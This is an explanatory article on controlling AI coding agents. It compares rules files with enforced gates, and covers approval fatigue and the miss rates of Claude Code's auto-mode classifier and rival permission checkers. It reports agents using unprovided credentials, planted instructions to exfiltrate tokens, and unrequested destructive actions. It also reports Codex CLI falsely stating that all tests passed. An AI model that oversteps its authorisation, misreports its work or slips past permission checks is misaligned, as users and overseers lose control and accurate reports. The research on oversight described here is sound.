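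A model may give written rules more weight than the code, even when the rules are out of date. According to Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices. One extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Written rules can change what agents do, but they can't guarantee compliance. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing read-only files, two models stopped doing so completely and a third still did sometimes. According to Anthropic, instructions in CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do, while Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules.

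Most security rules that programmers write for Claude Code have no matching built-in control. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and searched them for lines containing words such as "never", "must" and "only". A language model picked out the lines about security and judged whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could apply each rule without extra programming. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 lines. About 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. Yan's preferred estimate was 4.4%, which counts only rules that a control covers in full.

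A permission setting can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking the command that releases a software package, but it can't enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because someone or something has to decide what counts as a secret. Many rules don't match a permission setting because they include a condition. A programmer might want the agent to publish a package only when making a release, but a fixed block would also stop releases.

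Teams may enforce the other rules with their own checks, so the figure doesn't mean those rules are unprotected. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a person read in full, and most of the projects were recent and little known. Still, a programmer reading one of these files couldn't tell which rules the software could enforce, because both kinds look the same.

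### Testing a rules file against a gate

Dhuri tested directly whether a rules file works as a control. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in an archive before running it. The four agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code worked on twenty small three-step projects and the others on twelve. Every agent worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word file of rules for financial and medical software, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the tools' permission prompts so that they wouldn't affect the results.

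Tests that the agents couldn't read measured whether the finished programs did what the tasks asked. With the rules file, Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

A single line in the file caused the fall. It required certain operations to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect, so a customer who presses "pay" twice pays only once. To do this, the programs had to require a unique key with each request. The line gave payments as an example, but Codex CLI applied it to other requests for which the tasks hadn't mentioned idempotency, such as one for issuing access keys. The hidden tests didn't supply a unique key, so the programs rejected their requests.

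The same file also instructed agents to implement exactly what each task asked, which conflicted with its rule about keys in a way Dhuri hadn't planned. Three agents followed the task, while Codex CLI followed the rule. Its choice is defensible, since the file recommended the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests that passed were ones Codex CLI had written itself. These 11 steps came from only four projects, in which later steps inherited the first mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. They do show that a rule can make an agent do more than its user asked.

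Dhuri then gave three of the agents a reason to cross a boundary. Gemini CLI missed this part because its prepaid credit ran out. There were four kinds of boundary:

- A service refuses a request, and an older route marked "do not use" would finish the job.
- The agent's access token doesn't work, but a more powerful token is in another file, and the project's documents describe a destructive administrator command.
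- A file or message that the agent reads contains an instruction to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs no extra package.

For these tests, the rules file had one added rule about the boundary being tested. Each agent faced each boundary in five projects under all three conditions, which gave 15 runs per boundary and condition. For every boundary except the invented package, Dhuri also built a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate, which contained no AI model, compared each request with a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones.

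Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 single-step runs behind the gate. Three of those five runs had no rules file and two had the file. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

### Why the boundary test gives no verdict

Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the gate to see how often they would succeed in crossing. Because of a script error, the runs with no file and those with the rules file ran only with the gate in place at the three boundaries that had one. It is therefore unknown how often the agents would have crossed those boundaries without the gate, or whether the rules file would have made a difference.

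The 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate, and forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of them. These runs don't show how agents would behave with the rules but no gate, because the neutral file contained none of the rules under test. An agent whose requests are blocked may also behave differently from one whose requests get through. One OpenCode run sent seven forbidden requests to the gate, which refused them all.

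The samples were also too small to support a conclusion. Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition but had only 15. Even if no agent crosses a boundary in 15 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, so a difference of three attempts against two does not show whether the file had any effect.

One result suggests the rules file might have helped. In the destructive-command test, OpenCode found a powerful access token and used it to contact the service in all five runs without a file, in four of five with the neutral file, and in none with the rules file. The rules file prohibited using credentials that nobody had provided for the task, so the wording may have mattered. But in one of the five runs with the rules file, OpenCode tried to use a token from a backup file, and the gate stopped it. The result comes from one agent with five runs per condition, in a study with many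 other measurements, so a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice. The hidden-test results support this better than the boundary results do, because four agents read the same rule and one applied it very differently. The gate's perfect record may also overstate how well it would work in practice, since Dhuri designed both the forbidden requests and the list that blocked them, whereas a company has to anticipate dangerous requests.

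### What a rule can express and a gate can enforce

A gate can check only what the software can detect before the agent acts, such as which file the agent would change or which address it would contact. A written rule can also refer to what the model can infer from the conversation, such as whether the user wants a fix or only an explanation. Rules can therefore express far more than gates, but their effect depends on the model's judgement.

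The most natural rule for an adviser would be "don't change anything unless I ask you to". It is easy to write but hard to enforce, because overeager agents misjudge whether the user has asked. An ask mode avoids this problem by giving the user a switch that controls whether the agent can make changes. However, the agent then can't correct even a spelling mistake until the user switches back, and someone who finds this tiresome may stop using the mode.

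Once the user allows edits, a gate is much less able to keep the agent within the task. It could not easily have stopped Codex CLI from adding the unnecessary keys, because Codex CLI had permission to edit those files and added the unwanted lines in the same way as the wanted ones. A reviewer who compared the result with the request would have been more likely to notice the extra keys.

Yan suggests that coding tools show, beside each rule in the file, whether a built-in control supports it, and mark the rule as advisory if none does. A programmer who wrote "never edit the live settings" would then learn that the sentence was only a request to the model, and could also block edits to the settings file.

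## Approval by people and by automatic checks

Software can't easily tell whether the user would want a change, so coding tools have usually left that judgement to the user. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. In principle this keeps the agent in an advisory role, because a person decides on every step, even though the software carries it out.

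That is only true if the person judges each proposal. Suppose a programmer asks why a program is slow, and the agent asks for permission to run a command that rewrites the slow function. A programmer who reads the request can refuse and ask for an explanation instead. But if the programmer clicks "yes" without reading it, the result is the same as if the agent had been free to act without permission. People who face many such requests tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

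### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 97% approval rate could come from either careful or careless users. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and that the user refuses 30. A careful user might refuse all 10 dangerous prompts and another 20 for other reasons, while a careless user might refuse 30 harmless prompts and approve every dangerous one.

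Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be tired. A "don't ask again" button treats approval as a stable preference by turning one click into a lasting permission.

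Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

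A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. The user also sees it once, before work begins, whereas permission prompts interrupt a task the user is keen to finish. The higher rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans, so a tool might use their attention better by asking them to approve a plan and leaving most single commands to an automatic check.

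But a programmer might reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as because it uses the wrong library or involves too much work. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained anything harmful, or how many harmful plans users approved. A plan also leaves out most of the commands that the agent will later choose, so the agent can still delete a database after a user approves a sensible plan.

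People who carefully review an agent's code may still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards wouldn't reveal that an agent had read a password file while writing it.

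### One dangerous command among many

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers. The testers were told it was a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

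The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, a second AI model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

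Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. They might have done better if they had seen only a few doubtful commands instead of a long series of routine ones, but the study didn't test that.

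The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. The drop fits approval fatigue well, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command in a test environment. People might read commands more carefully when their own company's database is at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these concerns to explain entirely, but the exact figures may not apply to programmers at work. Because the commands were clearly dangerous,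 the study also provides little evidence about actions that are wrong only because the user didn't ask for them.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

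### How well people review in other settings

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

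One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. Members of this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest themselves. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison with this third group is less reliable because some of its members joined later, without random assignment.

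These people may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions instead of commands and had at most 18 decisions to make, more than a third of which concerned an overreaching action. The two studies also measure different things, which could explain some of the gap. Nobody wants a clearly dangerous command to run, but 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of it. If so, the approval prompt served its purpose, which is to let people consent to something extra.

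Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the provided tests didn't catch the fault, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

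A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The numbers are small, but the pattern matters for advisory systems in general because a good adviser is usually right, which gives users little reason to stay alert.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over several months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't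 becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and it would be reasonable to approve better code with fewer comments.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through misleading defaults. Supervising an agent made them less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they found the work tiring and noticed less of the rest of the page.

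### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way between approving every action and having no checks at all. By late November it was the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic described the original design as a series of steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
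2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the quick filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

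In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could falsely but persuasively claim, for example, that the user had already approved a deletion. Some human gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games gave in to persuasion, and withholding the agent's arguments protects the classifier from it. The classifier also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which might include planted instructions.

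Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. When it could also read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, it missed more of the overreaching actions in a test set. It missed the fewest when it read only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested, because it needs the user's words to tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

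The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a programmer asks "Can we fix this?" about a slow web service and the agent tries to restart the live server, the classifier should block the restart, because the programmer has only asked whether a fix is possible. Similarly, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

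### Error rates and mistaken consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the quick filter had rightly stopped. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%.

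Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more wrong blocks than right ones, because overreach is rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 that overreach and about 400 ordinary ones, so about one block in six would be correct. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the work, but if every block ended the session, users would probably switch the classifier off.

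In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a related approval as consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent responds with a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but did not approve the force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

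Human approvers can make the same mistake about their own words, but they know what they meant. The classifier has to infer their intent from a few sentences, and the one closest to giving permission may have been about something else.

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now sets stricter rules for consent. A user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" isn't enough without saying which branch will be overwritten. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. These rules target the right problem, though only a new test on real cases could show how many misses they prevent.

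Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by writing artificial attacks and inserting them into records of real coding sessions. The test led Anthropic to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading either figure as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise have no checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible advice, but the company's study of testers suggests that people may not follow it very well after fifty prompts.

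### Independent tests of permission classifiers

Researchers outside the company have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling computing tasks and deleting old files. They made the user's aim clear in each request but deliberately left open exactly what the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable.

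*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests in November to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which have similar checks. The table compares the results of both studies with the company's figures. Where possible, it counts only actions that reached a classifier.

| Test | Tool | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
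|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

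These results are compatible. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their figures and Anthropic's to the kind of work they tested, which they had deliberately made ambiguous. The last three rows can't be used to rank the products, because each classifier judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's classifier judged only 24 forbidden actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted those 24 actions, the number it missed varied between 10 and 16.

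The three classifiers in Yang and colleagues' test also wrongly blocked permitted actions at high rates, which leniency alone would not explain. A classifier that was only too lenient would miss many forbidden actions but block few permitted ones. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart on these requests.

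The main reason was that nobody had told them the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting someone else's files. The benchmark counted this as forbidden, but the request hadn't said whose files to delete. A stranger reviewing the action wouldn't have known either, but the user would have known at once. This is the strongest reason to keep asking the user, as long as the tool asks rarely enough for the user to read the question.

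Yang and colleagues then added a sentence or so to each request saying what the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, the classifiers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these statements included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. This is a best case, since the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's own answers, and real users would leave things out. Still, telling the agent and its checker what is allowed seems to help far more than improving the checker alone.

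Stronger checking models didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions with a stronger model from the same company. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower review, and the tool blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

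Some mistakes remained even when the rules were clear. Codex's checker rates whether the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. That may be a reasonable way to prevent disasters, but it doesn't keep an agent within its role, because an unrequested edit to a slow function is also small and reversible.

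A classifier that sees only the request and the action may also lack facts it needs. For example, a command to cancel a job might give only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in a list that the agent read earlier. Yang and colleagues tested this on several models using a common checking procedure. When the rules were stated, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations if the earlier results were hidden and 4% if they were shown. But across all the forbidden actions, showing the results didn't help when the rules were missing. This may partly explain why Anthropic found that extra information made its classifier worse in tests on real sessions where users had rarely spelled out the limits.

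### Judging what a command does

The text of a command doesn't always reveal its effects, which can depend on the project where it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy with no network access. A separate AI model reads a short report of the changes and decides whether the user's request covers them. If it doesn't, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

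They tested the system on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead an agent to cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, and 6.7% with their own system. The first two figures don't isolate the effect of auto mode, because the agent without approval ran in different software, and auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. In a fairer comparison that replaced only the classifier in Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

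The reports of effects also prevented many false alarms. On a second set of tasks, the approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when it had no report, and 1.0% when it had one. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system they had designed themselves, so an outside test would be useful. The method can't undo a sent email or a change to a remote database, so the copy has no network access.

A report like this could also help human approvers. The prompt "this will delete 14 files, including your only copy of the settings" is much easier to judge than a line of shell code. Approvers could still become fatigued, but each decision would be quicker and better informed.

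### Edits that never reach the classifier

None of these improvements would keep Claude Code in a question-only role, because many of the changes that matter never reach its classifier. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Including these edits raised the share of forbidden actions that got through from 70.3% to 81.0%.

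If a programmer asks why a function is slow and the agent responds by rewriting it, the edit goes ahead at the second step. It never reaches the model that was instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, so the instruction has no effect. Anthropic allows such edits because the user can review them later in the project's version history, and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. That reasoning makes sense when the user has asked for changes, but someone who wanted only an explanation has to review code they never requested.

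Auto mode may even make this more likely. According to Anthropic, it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them.

The classifier treats an instruction given in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. But it applies the limit only to actions it reviews, and the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A user who wants only answers therefore needs plan mode or a rule that blocks the editing tool. Such a rule applies in every mode, and the classifier can then check shell commands against the stated limit.
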